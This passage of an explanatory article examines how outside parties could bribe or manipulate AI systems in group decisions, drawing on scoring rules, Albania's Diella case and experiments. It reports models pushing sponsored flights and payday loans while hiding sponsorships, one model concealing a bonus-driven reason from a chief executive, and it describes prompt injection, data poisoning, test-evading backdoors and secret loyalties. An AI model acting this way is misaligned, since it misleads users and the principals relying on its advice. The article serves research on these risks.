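# Bribery and manipulation of AI participants in group decisions by outside parties

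## What it means to bribe an AI participant

Some decisions are made by putting one question to several AI systems and combining their replies, sometimes by simply averaging them. The replies may be forecasts, scores, votes or recommendations. Anyone who gains from a particular result has a reason to influence these systems, and one way to do so is to pay. Compared with bribing a human expert or official, it is less obvious who receives the payment, or what could even count as one.

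Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, describe the problem with human experts. A city government must decide how much to invest in flood defences, so it asks climate scientists how likely an extreme storm is in the next five years. One scientist may own property that would lose value if a barrier went up nearby, and so understate the risk. Another may take money from a construction company and overstate the risk. The problem has the same structure if AI forecasting systems replace the scientists.

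In the AI version, the city is the principal, the body that the decision is for. Five AI systems, the participants, each report the probability of a severe flood within five years. Together they form the panel. The aggregator is whatever turns their reports into one decision. Here it is a formula that averages the reports and releases $1 million for each percentage point, but it could also be a vote count or another AI model that reads five written opinions. The outside party is a construction firm that wants the city to spend more because it would build the barriers.

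Suppose the honest forecasts are 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 percent. Their average is 20 percent, so the city spends $20 million. If the firm gets the middle forecaster to report 70 percent instead of 20, the average rises to 30 percent and the spending to $30 million. Wüthrich and colleagues write such a rule as f(Q) = ℓ · Q̄, where Q̄ is the average of the forecasters' beliefs and the slope ℓ is how strongly spending responds to that average. Here ℓ is $100 million, the amount the city would spend if all five systems were certain of a flood.

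Every participant also has an owner, the company that trained or operates it. The owner is on the participant's side of the transaction, so it does not count as an outside party. Paying the owner for the participant's report therefore counts as paying the participant, even if the AI system never learns of the payment.

### The definition

A payment is a bribe when all of the following hold:

- An outside party supplies the value. The construction firm qualifies; the city, paying its forecasters a fee, does not.
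- The outside party gives or promises the value for a distorted report, meaning one that differs from the report the participant would have made on the same evidence without the payment.
- The principal has not agreed to the arrangement.

A report is distorted if it departs from the participant's honest estimate, even if that estimate is wrong. If a forecaster's best estimate of the chance of a flood is 20 percent and its owner takes money for a report of 40 percent, the report is distorted even if the river floods the following spring. A firm can also change a forecast without distorting it. If the firm sends the forecaster genuine river measurements and the estimate rises to 35 percent, the city is better informed, whatever the firm's motive. A firm that sends only the measurements that favour a barrier is manipulating the forecaster, but this is not bribery either, because the firm has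 bought nothing.

The requirement of consent resembles a rule in the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains that a human agent owes the principal a duty of loyalty, so everything the agent does within the relationship must be for the principal's benefit, and the agent may not use the position to obtain material benefits. The paper limits the comparison with software, because a human agent agrees to the role and can face financial or criminal penalties for betraying it, while an AI system does not agree and cannot be penalized in these ways. A workable definition of bribery therefore cannot require guilt or intention on the AI system's part. The three conditions above meet this standard because they concern the exchange and the principal's consent to it.

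### Neighbouring threats

A participant's own stake can distort its report as much as a bribe can. One of the five forecasters might belong to an insurer that would pay fewer claims if the city had a high barrier. Riedl and Desai give a plainer example, from commerce, of an agent that is disloyal without being bribed by a third party. A buyer sends the agent to purchase 100 widgets for $10,000. The agent finds them for $9,000, bills the buyer the full amount and keeps the difference.

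What the principal can do depends on whether forecasters have their own stake in the decision or are bribed by a third party. Wüthrich and colleagues prove that when forecasters have their own stakes, no payment scheme with a finite budget can guarantee the decision that honest beliefs would have produced, unless the decision ignores beliefs. If the third party is rational, however, a large enough budget removes the reason to bribe under a certain family of decision rules, because the briber has to fund the payment out of its own gain. The construction firm would have to spend part of its profit on a bribe, whereas the insurer already has an interest in the barrier and pays nothing to maintain it.

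In prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material that the participant will read, without offering anything in exchange. For example, a web page on river levels might contain a hidden instruction for AI readers to report at least 70 percent.

An attacker who poisons training data acts before the city has assembled its panel, planting text that a developer will collect and use to train its next model. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) reports that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that the developer of the DeepSeek R1 model used for training, and that users could then get past the model's safety guardrails. It also cites Anthropic researchers' finding that 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase switches on, into models of 600 million to 13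 billion parameters. The attacker may spend a lot of money on this, but none of it goes to the participant or its owner.

A secret loyalty is the most ambitious thing an attacker could train into a model. Banerjee and Aarne use the term for a model trained to advance an attacker's interests on its own initiative, across many situations and without a trigger. They judged that models at the time of writing lacked the awareness and agency for this, but that later ones might soon have both. They worry least about plain systematic bias, because standard evaluations find it fairly easily. By that reasoning, an AI forecaster that overstated every flood would soon be caught, while one that did so only when a particular firm's name appeared in the documents would be harder to catch. Banerjee and Aarne also describe backdoors that need two triggers at once, one of them a company name, so that they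 stay dormant in the developer's tests.

A model with a secret loyalty needs no offer at the time of the decision, so nobody can intercept one and the principal has nothing to outbid. A secret loyalty can still result from a bribe. If the construction firm pays an engineer at the forecaster's developer to train the loyalty in, the firm has committed ordinary bribery to obtain the model's later reports.

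Collusion requires no outside party. The five forecasters, or their owners, might agree to report similar numbers because outliers lose contracts. A briber could exploit such an agreement by paying one member and letting the others follow.

### Forms of payment

The simplest form of bribery is paying the AI system's owner, which doesn't require a theory of what the system values. The firm pays the company that operates a forecaster, and someone there edits the system's instructions, data or output. If one company operates three of the five forecasters, a single payment can affect three reports.

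Some AI systems control resources, such as a spending account, a budget of computing time or paid access to data. An outsider could add to these directly without the owner's knowledge. The addition can be a bribe whether or not the system enjoys it, because the system uses these resources for its tasks and having more changes what it can do.

A more unusual bribe is a promise about the system's future. The firm might offer to argue against replacing the system with a newer model, or to keep a copy running after the owner retires it. Such an offer has value only if the system actually acts to bring about these outcomes, which experiments can test. The firm may also be unable to keep its promise.

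An outsider can also bribe a system by offering something that advances the goal its owner gave it. Suppose the owner has instructed a forecasting system to become as accurate as possible across all the rivers of a region. The construction firm holds private readings from forty river gauges and offers them in exchange for one inflated report to the city. Accepting would serve the system's goal, because it would make one forecast worse and thousands better. This form of bribery seems the hardest to guard against, because the system needs no selfish motive to accept, and an owner who checked only the overall score would see it go up.

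Any of these payments can be a fixed amount or a share of the result. Wüthrich and colleagues model the bribe as a share, with the briber promising a forecaster a certain amount for each unit the principal spends. At one cent per dollar, the forecaster's side would receive $200,000 if the city spent $20 million and $300,000 if it spent $30 million. Each percentage point the forecaster adds to its report moves the average by a fifth of a point, which raises spending by $200,000 and earns the forecaster's side $2,000.

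### Hard cases

If a travel assistant puts a hotel at the top of its list because the hotel paid, the payment is not a bribe when the listing is marked as sponsored and the user chose the free version of the service knowing that hotels pay for placement. The payment changed the ranking, but the user agreed to that. The user agreed only to what was disclosed, so if the hotel's money also led the assistant to leave out a poor fire-safety record, the part of the payment that bought the omission was a bribe. A notice buried in the terms of service is a weaker kind of consent. A reasonable test is whether the principal knew enough to correct for the payment, as the city could if it learned that the construction firm sponsored one of its forecasters.

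Bribery is harder to identify when the owner instructs an AI system to favour a seller, because the system is doing what it was told. In Riedl and Desai's example, a user wants an item for less than $500. The assistant finds it at $450 and at $425 and picks the $450 offer, because the company that owns the assistant has a deal with that seller. The user may never find out that the cheaper offer existed. Riedl and Desai call this the agentic loyalty problem and note that a human agent who behaved this way would have breached the duty of loyalty. Whether it was bribery depends on the deal. If the seller paid for the preference, all three conditions hold and the owner took a bribe. If the company was steering users to its own shop, no outsider paid, and the competing incentive is the owner's own.

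In the third case, an AI system receives a message saying that $10,000 is waiting for it, but it has no account, no means of spending money and no owner who will collect. Nothing of value has reached or will reach the participant's side, so if the forecast changes anyway, the wording of the message changed it, and the case counts as manipulation without payment. The distinction matters because a principal can try to make real bribes too expensive for the outside party, but an empty promise takes only a few lines of text, and the firm can send it to all five forecasters as often as it likes.

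### Paying for an honest forecast

The city is not limited to hoping for honesty. It can pay its forecasters in a way that makes honesty the most profitable course, as long as they have nothing else at stake. A payment formula with this property is a proper scoring rule. It pays according to the report and to what then happens, and a forecaster's expected payment is highest when it reports what it believes. (Strictly proper rules make the truthful report the only one that does best.)

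The best-known example is the quadratic rule, often called the Brier score. Let r be the reported probability, and let o be 1 if the flood comes and 0 if it does not. The city pays $10,000 × (1 − (r − o)²). A forecaster that believes the risk is 20 percent faces these prospects:

| Report | Payment if it floods | Payment if it does not | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $3,600 | $9,600 | $8,400 |
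| 30% | $5,100 | $9,100 | $8,300 |
| 70% | $9,100 | $5,100 | $5,900 |

The expected payment in the top row is 0.2 × $3,600 + 0.8 × $9,600, and the other rows are calculated the same way. A forecaster who believes q but reports r expects to lose $10,000 × (r − q)² compared with reporting q. Because the loss grows with the square of the exaggeration, small lies cost little. Exaggerating by ten points costs $100, while exaggerating by fifty costs $2,500. If the forecaster is an AI, the money would go to its owner, or the score would be used to train the system. The arithmetic is the same provided that the owner or the system acts to raise the expected score.

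The guarantee no longer holds once the forecaster has another stake. Under the construction firm's offer of one cent per dollar, a forecaster who exaggerates by ten points gains $20,000 and loses $100. Wüthrich and colleagues note that the standard theory of scoring rules leaves out such stakes, and they believe theirs is the first formal treatment of forecasters who care about the decision their forecasts inform.

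### Diella and the agency that runs it

Another response to competing incentives is to hand the work to a system that supposedly has none. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI "minister" named Diella. He promised that it would oversee all public procurement and be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, and that tenders would become "100 percent free from corruption", according to the Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). In parliament, Diella's avatar delivered lines saying that, unlike humans, it had no relatives to favour and no friends to award contracts to, according to Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția*.

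Diella has much less power than its title suggests. It began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helps citizens use the government's online services portal. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, in El País of Uruguay, reports that Diella has no staff or budget of its own and that the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) develops and manages it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. A year after the announcement, the work on tenders was still in development and the team had only just finished drafting the technical specifications, the head of Albania's procurement agency told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network. Digi24 noted that Rama had said the government was delegating only the fast processing of data to Diella, not final decisions.

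Albania's Constitutional Court has since settled much of the legal question. On 8 October 2026 it rejected a request by 39 opposition members of parliament to annul the decrees behind Diella's appointment, and it published its reasons on 9 November. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the court described Diella as an AI platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently, a tool for processing procurement data faster. The court found nothing in the decrees that made Diella a member of the Council of Ministers. The decrees remain in force and assign responsibility for setting up and running Diella to the prime minister. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

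Meanwhile the officials who ran AKSHI have come under criminal investigation. In December 2025 prosecutors placed the agency's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy under house arrest. IntelliNews's *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) summarises findings up to August 2026 by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists. Prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, some of them in cash hidden in wine boxes, and authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. Prosecutors also suspect that someone had a technology entrepreneur kidnapped and threatened with death to make him drop appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. As of August 2026 they had indicted none of the accused. Albeu's *VIDEO/ Former AKSHI director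 Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case* describes Karçanaj as the former director and shows her reporting to the special prosecutor's office, as she is required to do.

None of this is evidence that anyone bribed or corrupted Diella. IntelliNews noted that its development was not among the suspect tenders, and El País reported no sign that anyone had used the platform for wrongdoing. A story about a thieving AI minister, which the speaker of Russia's lower house repeated in December 2025, came from a Croatian satirical website, according to Holod's *Создателей борющегося со взятками ИИ-министра заподозрили в коррупции* (2026). Diella also had no working role in tenders, so a briber would have had very little to gain from it.

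In this case, the alleged bribes went to the people who ran the tenders, who also ran the system that was supposed to make tenders incorruptible. According to Holod, an expert on law and the Western Balkans at King's College London told the New York Times that Diella's makers might have set its algorithms to let dubious contracts through or to give the government unreliable data. Erjon Curraj, a specialist in digital transformation cited by 24-ore's *OCCRP*, made a similar point about the people who build such a system, supply its data, maintain it and check its results.

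In the flood example, the construction firm does not need to know what an AI forecaster values. It can pay whoever writes the forecaster's instructions, chooses which river data it sees, or passes its forecast on to the city. The three conditions already cover such a payment, because the operator acts on the participant's side. Albania's court similarly held that legal responsibility for work done through AI always stays with the official or body to whom the law gave the power. It also held that institutions must be able to suspend a system when someone may have manipulated its data.

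## What models do when someone pays for their advice

The construction firm that wants a higher flood forecast can promise something to the forecasting system itself or pay the company that runs the system. Whether a model responds to an offer made to it is a separate question from whether its advice changes when the money goes to its owner or employer. Researchers have run several informative experiments on the second question and very few on the first.

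### Offers made to the model

The study closest to a direct test is *AI Agents Decline Free Beer but Have a Big Heart*, which Cesarano, Andersson and colleagues wrote for SIGBOVIK, a humorous computer science conference. They gave eleven AI agents (language models connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line) the details of a prepaid credit card with $5 of real money on it. A message called the money a thank-you gift to spend on anything the agent liked online. Seven agents refused, and one started to consider the options but never finished. Three gave the $5 to charity, although nobody had suggested donating. None bought anything for itself.

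Most of the refusals concerned the card rather than the gift. GPT-5.1 told the team to freeze the card because they had exposed its number. MiniMax 2.5 concluded that the card was stolen or fake and that the message was a scam. Claude's browser extension cited a rule against entering card details into websites, even with permission. Only a few answers mentioned wanting things. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, replied that it had no personal desires and no use for purchases, but it was running in the folder that held the draft paper and guessed that it was part of an experiment. The $5 was a gift rather than a bribe, since the team asked for nothing in return, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent that refuses to type a card number into a form would still bias a forecast in exchange for a donation. The team also ran each set-up only once.

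Two of the donations came from the same ChatGPT browser agent. When it had access to its memory of the account holder, it chose the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and explained that this suited a cybersecurity researcher. With memory off, it chose Médecins Sans Frontières. Two runs are weak evidence, but they suggest that a model's preferences may be hard to determine because its choices can vary with the account it is using.

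A tournament in May 2025 came closer to bribery because the money depended on what the models reported. The organisers offered a pool of $100 to models that reported their own misalignment, meaning behaviour or goals that depart from what their developers intended. Each model's share would depend on how important and convincing its evidence was, and the model could say how to spend that share. Each model answered five times. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported itself all five times and Gemini 2.0 Flash once, mostly for familiar faults such as making things up or producing biased text when prompted. Models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 generally said they were not misaligned. The organisers then spent the money as the winners had asked, on a donation to alignment research and a test of Gemini 2.0 Flash for stereotyping.

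An offer like this also rewards false confessions. Claude Sonnet 4 pointed this out, and Gemini 2.5 Pro submitted its own interest in writing a compelling entry as evidence of misalignment. There is little sign that the money affected the answers, however. The organisers got similar answers while trying out the prompt with a notice at the top saying that this was a test and that they would not pay. The notice also asked the models to behave as if the offer were real, so the comparison is loose, but it is the only one available between a paid and an unpaid version.

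### What a deal with an AI requires

Several writers on AI safety have considered how a developer could offer a misaligned model something in exchange for revealing its aims or working honestly. In their accounts, the AI must want something the developer can provide, believe the developer will provide it, and be able to keep its side of the agreement later in a way the developer can check.

These conditions roughly multiply, so a deal fails if any of them is close to zero, but otherwise strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Suppose an AI values money in proportion to the amount and thinks it has a 10 percent chance of being paid. A promise of $10,000 is then worth $1,000 to it. If it would want $2,000 to misreport, the briber has to offer $20,000, and would have to offer even more if the AI thought payment was less likely.

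This literature is about offers from developers, or from researchers working with them. None of it was written to predict how models respond to bribes, so applying it to an outside party is an inference. Some of the conditions seem harder for a briber to meet than for a developer, and others easier.

The first condition is harder for the briber to meet, because the developer controls much of what a model might want, such as continued deployment or a high score in training. A construction firm can at most lobby the developer for them.

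A model has good reason to doubt any offer of payment, whether it is a bribe or a legitimate deal, because developers can plant false facts in a model through training and routinely test models with invented scenarios. Even if the offer is real, an AI cannot own property or enforce a contract, and its owner could empty any account opened in its name. The usual suggestion for making an offer credible is to pay quickly, in a form that the AI can verify and nobody can reverse. A briber could do that too, for example by making a public donation before the forecast is due.

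A briber may find it easier to get what it pays for than a developer who pays a model for honest safety research. The developer may be unable to tell whether the work was honest, but a firm that pays for a forecast of 70 percent can check the forecast if the city publishes each one. The firm also doesn't need a model with stable goals over months, provided that the model receives the offer and reports its forecast in the same session. Otherwise, the model may have no record of the offer when it reports.

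The least demanding standard in this literature requires only that the model behave differently when someone makes an offer and that it respond to whether the other side keeps its promises. A briber who needs just one false report doesn't need the second condition, because an empty promise would work as well.

### Commissions for the company that runs the model

There is much better evidence on what models do when the money goes to their owner. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models from seven families as assistants on a flight-booking site. For a user who wanted to fly on a given date, the model could recommend a cheaper flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much and earned the site a commission. The researchers put the site's interest into the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), worded as encouragement rather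 than an order. They chose the sponsoring airlines at random in each trial so that a model's preference for a brand would not affect the result. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. A second experiment tested whether models would bring up the sponsored alternative, and whether they would disclose the sponsorship, after the user had asked to book a flight with an airline that was not a sponsor. The table gives results for five models, averaged over types of user and reasoning settings.

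| Model | Recommended the dearer, sponsored flight | Hid the sponsorship when raising a sponsored alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% |

Claude 4.5 Opus was the least likely of the five models to push the sponsored flight but the most likely to leave out that it was sponsored. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about prices, durations or stopovers from any model. Instead, the models distorted their advice through what they recommended, how warmly they described it and what they omitted. Grok 4.1 Fast described the sponsored flight more favourably than the requested one about 95 percent of the time, while Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did.

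If the user did not know about the commission, the airline's payment counts as a bribe to the owner. In this experiment, unlike the flood case, one model advised one customer, with no panel to outvote it.

The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users whose messages suggested that they were well off (64 percent on average) than to those who seemed poor (49 percent). When the researchers stated that the user could afford only the cheaper ticket, models still recommended the expensive one in 21 percent of cases.

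The most troubling result concerns payday loans, which are short-term loans at very high cost. The researchers encouraged each model to promote certain lenders when this was necessary for the user's benefit, then had a user in serious financial trouble ask for advice. Nine of the ten models tested recommended the lenders in at least 60 percent of trials. Claude 4.5 Opus, given the same instruction, did so in at most 1 percent.

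### Money or instructions?

It would be natural to read these results as models responding to money. But the models received no money, and they barely responded to how much the company would get. Wu and colleagues ran a version in which they told the model the user's wealth and the commission rate, and then fitted this formula to its choices:

P(sponsored) = σ(α + β(c₀ − c₁)/w + γ r c₁)

Here c₁ is the price of the sponsored flight, c₀ the price of the cheaper one, w the user's wealth and r the commission rate. The function σ converts any number into a probability. The constant α measures the model's general tendency to recommend the sponsor, β how strongly the extra cost to the user, relative to the user's wealth, affects its recommendation, and γ how strongly the commission does. On a $1,400 ticket the commission is $14 at a rate of 1 percent and $280 at 20 percent, so a model that gave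 weight to its owner's income would have a clearly positive γ. Most models responded to the user's wealth. Their response to the commission was weaker and less consistent, and for several of them γ was zero or negative. The researchers caution that some models already recommended the sponsor so often that a higher commission could have little further effect.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) reports a replication with GPT-3.5 Turbo that tested twelve combinations of commission and user wealth, with 100 trials each. Raising the commission from 1 to 20 percent changed the share of sponsored recommendations by between −5 and +4 percentage points, depending on the user's wealth. Raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the share by about 80 percentage points. A ceiling effect does not explain why a higher commission failed to increase the share at low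 wealth, because the model recommended the sponsored flight to only 15 percent of users with $500 when the commission was 1 percent, and to 10 percent when it was 20 percent.

The payment therefore seems to buy an instruction. The airline pays the company, the company tells the model what it would prefer, and how far the model complies depends on the model and the user. The size of the payment matters to the company, which has to decide whether the commission is worth the risk to its reputation, but it has little effect on the model. For the construction firm, this would mean that a false forecast costs whatever the forecaster's owner will accept, and that paying more does not overcome any resistance from the model itself.

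### A request for a table

Maier and colleagues repeated the flight, booking, homework and loan experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and found the same main result. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9 percent of trials on average, ranging from 17 percent for Phi-4-mini to 81 percent for Qwen3.5-9B. The two OpenAI models recommended it in 53 percent.

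They then added one of four short requests to the user's message to test what a user could do about it. Each request was at most thirty tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word).

| Added request | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
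| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

This is a striking effect for one sentence, and larger than the effect of changing the operator's instructions. When the researchers rewrote the system prompt so that GPT-4o was to serve only the customer, its rate fell from 45 percent to 26 percent. But the most effective request not only asked for a table but also told the model to choose the cheapest acceptable flight, which is enough to determine the answer when the two flights differ mainly in price. A city asking for the probability of a flood can't give a similar rule, because it needs forecasters precisely when it doesn't know how to identify the right answer. The request to disregard sponsors is easier to apply to other tasks, and it also worked well.

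The models did worse in the loan experiment than in the original. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted payday lenders in all 200 trials, and the ten open models did so in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues argue that users' own precautions don't protect them from harmful products, because someone in financial distress is in no position to compare offers, but they did not test this. They tried the four requests only on the flight task, so nobody knows whether a similar request would have stopped the models from promoting the loans.

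The first attempts at the replication show that measurements of this kind can depend heavily on the AI judge that classifies the models' answers. At first the judge had too few tokens to finish its reasoning, and the measured share of sponsored recommendations was 4.7 percent. In another early version, the judge could see the model's private reasoning as well as its answer. Because the word "sponsor" appeared in that reasoning, the judge classified the model as having informed the user, and the measured rate of hidden sponsorship was 3 percent, compared with about 96 percent in the original study. Even in the final version, the share of sponsored recommendations from the open models was 47, 65 or 71 percent, depending on which of three judges classified the same answers. The effect of the table request was nearly the same under all three.

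### Steering through wording and questions

In the flight experiments the model chose what to recommend, but a model can also influence a decision by how it describes options that someone else has chosen. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) tested this with a simulated travel agency. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote sales messages under the instruction to "maximize platform commission". A second model played the traveller and read either the sales message or a bare statement of the same package's price, commission rate and extras. It rated how suitable, trustworthy and risky the package seemed, and how urgent the purchase seemed. A fixed formula then determined whether the traveller accepted. Under this formula, the message could shift the traveller's valuation by at most 5 percent of the budget, or $50 on a $1,000 budget.

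With Qwen-14B as the traveller, the sales message raised acceptance by 7.7 percentage points over 143 pairs, a net change of eleven decisions. With Llama-3.1-8B, it raised acceptance by 3.5 points, which was not statistically significant, but a larger follow-up of 270 pairs found a significant increase of 3.0 points. Liu tested only travellers who were close to the line between accepting and refusing, so these figures do not apply to travellers in general. The sales message also differed from the bare statement in two ways, because it served the commission and was written as persuasive prose. A message written to help the traveller might also have raised acceptance. The experiment does show that a message written for commission can change a decision when the package and the traveller stay the same.

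Liu reports that Salvi and colleagues ran experiments in which 2,012 people chose e-books, a fifth of which were sponsored. Participants picked a sponsored book 61 percent of the time when a language model was persuading them and 22 percent of the time with ordinary search, and most did not notice the steering. It is less clear that the steering left them worse off, because the share of people who would rather keep their book than take $1 did not differ significantly between the two groups.

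Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, moved the bias a step earlier, to the question the assistant asks before recommending anything. One model asked a simulated shopper a single question about two products. A separate recommender received the products, the question and the answer, but no information about which product was sponsored.

In one example, headphones A score 9 out of 10 on the first feature, 4 on comfort and 6 on battery life. Headphones B, the sponsored product, score 4, 10 and 6. The shopper cares mostly about the first feature, with weights of 0.68, 0.22 and 0.10, so A is clearly the better choice, with a value of 0.76 against 0.52 for B after a small adjustment for price. But the assistant asks only whether comfort or battery life matters more, leaving out the first feature. The shopper truthfully says comfort. The recommender then honestly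 recommends B, because B is far more comfortable and the two have equal battery life.

Across 40 test cases, a neutral question led to the sponsored product 40 percent of the time. The share was the same when the model asking the question was told that the platform benefited from one product but was instructed to remain helpful. It rose to 70 percent only when Li explicitly instructed the model to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out its rival's, which made the simulated shopper worse off in 12 cases and better off in none. A second recommender from another developer made the same choices when given the same questions and answers. An AI judge approved all 20 of the biased conversations it read when asked whether each recommendation followed from the shopper's answer, but flagged the problem in all 20 when asked to rate whether the question had covered the real trade-off.

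The mild instruction had no effect here, while similar encouragement changed most recommendations in the flight experiment. The tasks differ, and so do the models. GPT-6 Sol, which asked the questions here, is considerably newer than any model in the flight experiment. Forty invented cases built on one template can't show which difference mattered. The result means that a bribe to whoever writes a panel's question could distort the reports of forecasters whom nobody has paid.

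### A bonus for the boss

In all the commission experiments, someone told the model, gently or firmly, what the company wanted. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) tested models without telling them this. It asked eight models from eight developers to recommend how much a fictional company should invest, and gave them a document showing that the chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. In half the trials, the company was on course for $9.84 million. In the other half, it was on course for $9.77 million, and cutting a $75,000 research programme or an $80,000 marketing campaign would close the gap. Two sentences in the system prompt specified whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. Every version of the prompt instructed the model to be objective and to consider the company's long-term value.

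The outcome was the share of the budget that the model recommended cutting. When the bonus was at risk, this share rose by 8.1 percentage points for models reporting to the chief executive, 3.5 points for those reporting to the board and 4.3 points for those reporting to the auditor. For the $75,000 research programme, 8.1 points is about $6,000. Some of the increase could be a reasonable response to a company falling short of its target, whoever is asking. The effect of working for the person with the bonus is therefore the difference between the chief executive and auditor groups, 8.1 − 4.3 = 3.8 points.

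That difference narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.065, one-sided). Comparing the chief executive with the board and auditor together gave a difference of 4.2 points (p = 0.027). Two further checks support the explanation. When the decision was about buying equipment, which does not affect operating income, the threat to the bonus made no detectable difference. In a follow-up with four models that all reported to the same person, cuts rose by 12.2 points when the bonus was that person's and by 4.2 points when it was a colleague's.

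Five of the eight models showed a significant increase when reporting to the chief executive, but o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku did not. So and Imas chose the eight after pilot tests to include both more and less responsive models, so the proportion does not estimate how common the behaviour is.

Some recommendations openly gave the bonus as a reason for the cut. In one published trial, the model wrote in its reasoning that the cut would secure the bonus and that the bonus should not drive the decision. It then sent the chief executive a recommendation to cut that mentioned only business risks. A general instruction to identify conflicts of interest reduced the effect by an uncertain amount. Telling the model that the $250,000 bonus was a conflict and must not influence its advice reduced the effect from 9.7 points to 1.9. That result is encouraging, but the principal must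 know about the payment to give such an instruction.

The bonus came from the company, which had agreed to it, and not from an outside party, so this was not bribery either. But it suggests that evidence of a person's interest can be enough to make a model favour the person it works for, without any instruction to do so. If so, an outsider who pays a manager might get a distorted report without the manager touching the system's prompt, as long as the payment appears in the documents the model reads. No one has tested this, and a real bribe-taker would have good reason to keep the payment out of those documents.

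### Simulated governments

Most of these experiments concern one adviser. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, studied whole institutions, with 21 to 28 AI agents playing ministries, courts, parliaments and central banks. They tested six models in three invented structures: a centralised one labelled communist, a mixed one labelled socialist with an elected legislature, and a federal one with separated powers. The labels do not stand for real countries. An AI judge checked 28,112 transcript segments for signs of corruption, and a run counted as corrupt if at least one of its segments passed the threshold.

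Results for the same model varied widely between structures. What the researchers call core corruption appeared in 0 percent of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's runs under the socialist structure, 10 percent under the communist one and 60 percent under the federal one. The figures for GPT-5 Mini were 30, 75 and 42 percent. One small model, Qwen3.5-4B, reached 100 percent under every structure. The researchers conclude that structure mattered more than the choice of model, except for models that were corrupt in every setting.

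Each of these percentages comes from only 8 to 12 runs. Claude's 60 percent and 0 percent represent six and zero runs out of ten. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is the widest for any model in the study, and the smaller differences could easily disappear with more runs. The structures differed in the number and type of agents as well as in how they divided power, so it is hard to say which feature was responsible. People also rated 200 of the segments. The majority of raters considered 82 percent of the segments flagged by the judge to be corrupt, and the judge flagged 74 percent of the segments that the majority considered corrupt.

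The study has a more basic gap on bribery, because the researchers did not include an outside party with money to offer. Core corruption pools bribery and kickbacks with seven other categories, including theft, fraud and nepotism, and the researchers do not report how often agents accepted bribes. The study gives a city reason to think that a model's good record in one institution may not carry over to another, but it does not show how a panel of forecasters would respond to the construction firm.

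### The untested offer

Experiments have shown that payment distorts a model's advice when the money goes to the model's owner and the model is then instructed or encouraged to act on it. The effect is large in many models but weaker in others. A second laboratory has replicated the flight result, but nearly all the evidence comes from simulated customers and invented products. One study, with a borderline main result, provides some support for the claim that models favour a superior's financial interest without being instructed to.

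Researchers have hardly tested whether a model will give someone a false report in return for an offer made to the model itself. The $5 card came with no request, and the tournament paid for confessions that the organisers wanted to be true. Neither result shows whether models can be bribed.

A proper test would not be difficult to run. It would give a forecasting model river data that support an estimate of about 20 percent and compare four versions of the same session. In the first, the firm sends nothing. In the second, it asks for a forecast of 40 percent and offers nothing. In the third, it makes the same request and promises a donation to a charity of the model's choice. In the fourth, it makes the same request and promise after showing the model records of earlier donations that the model can verify. The difference in forecasts between the second and third versions would measure the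 effect of the offer, and the difference between the third and fourth would measure the effect of making the offer credible. Without the second version, an experimenter could easily mistake compliance with a request for the effect of a bribe.

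## Manipulation without payment

A forecasting model that turned down every bribe could still give the city a false forecast, because it relies on documents, notes it has stored from earlier sessions and what people tell it. The construction firm may be able to change any of these without offering anyone anything.

The firm can instruct the forecaster by hiding a command in a web page, deceive it by filling the page with invented flood records, or write to it to argue for a higher figure. Developers can train a model to ignore instructions from strangers, but a forecaster that also ignored all evidence from strangers would have little evidence to base its forecasts on.

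### Instructions hidden in scientific papers

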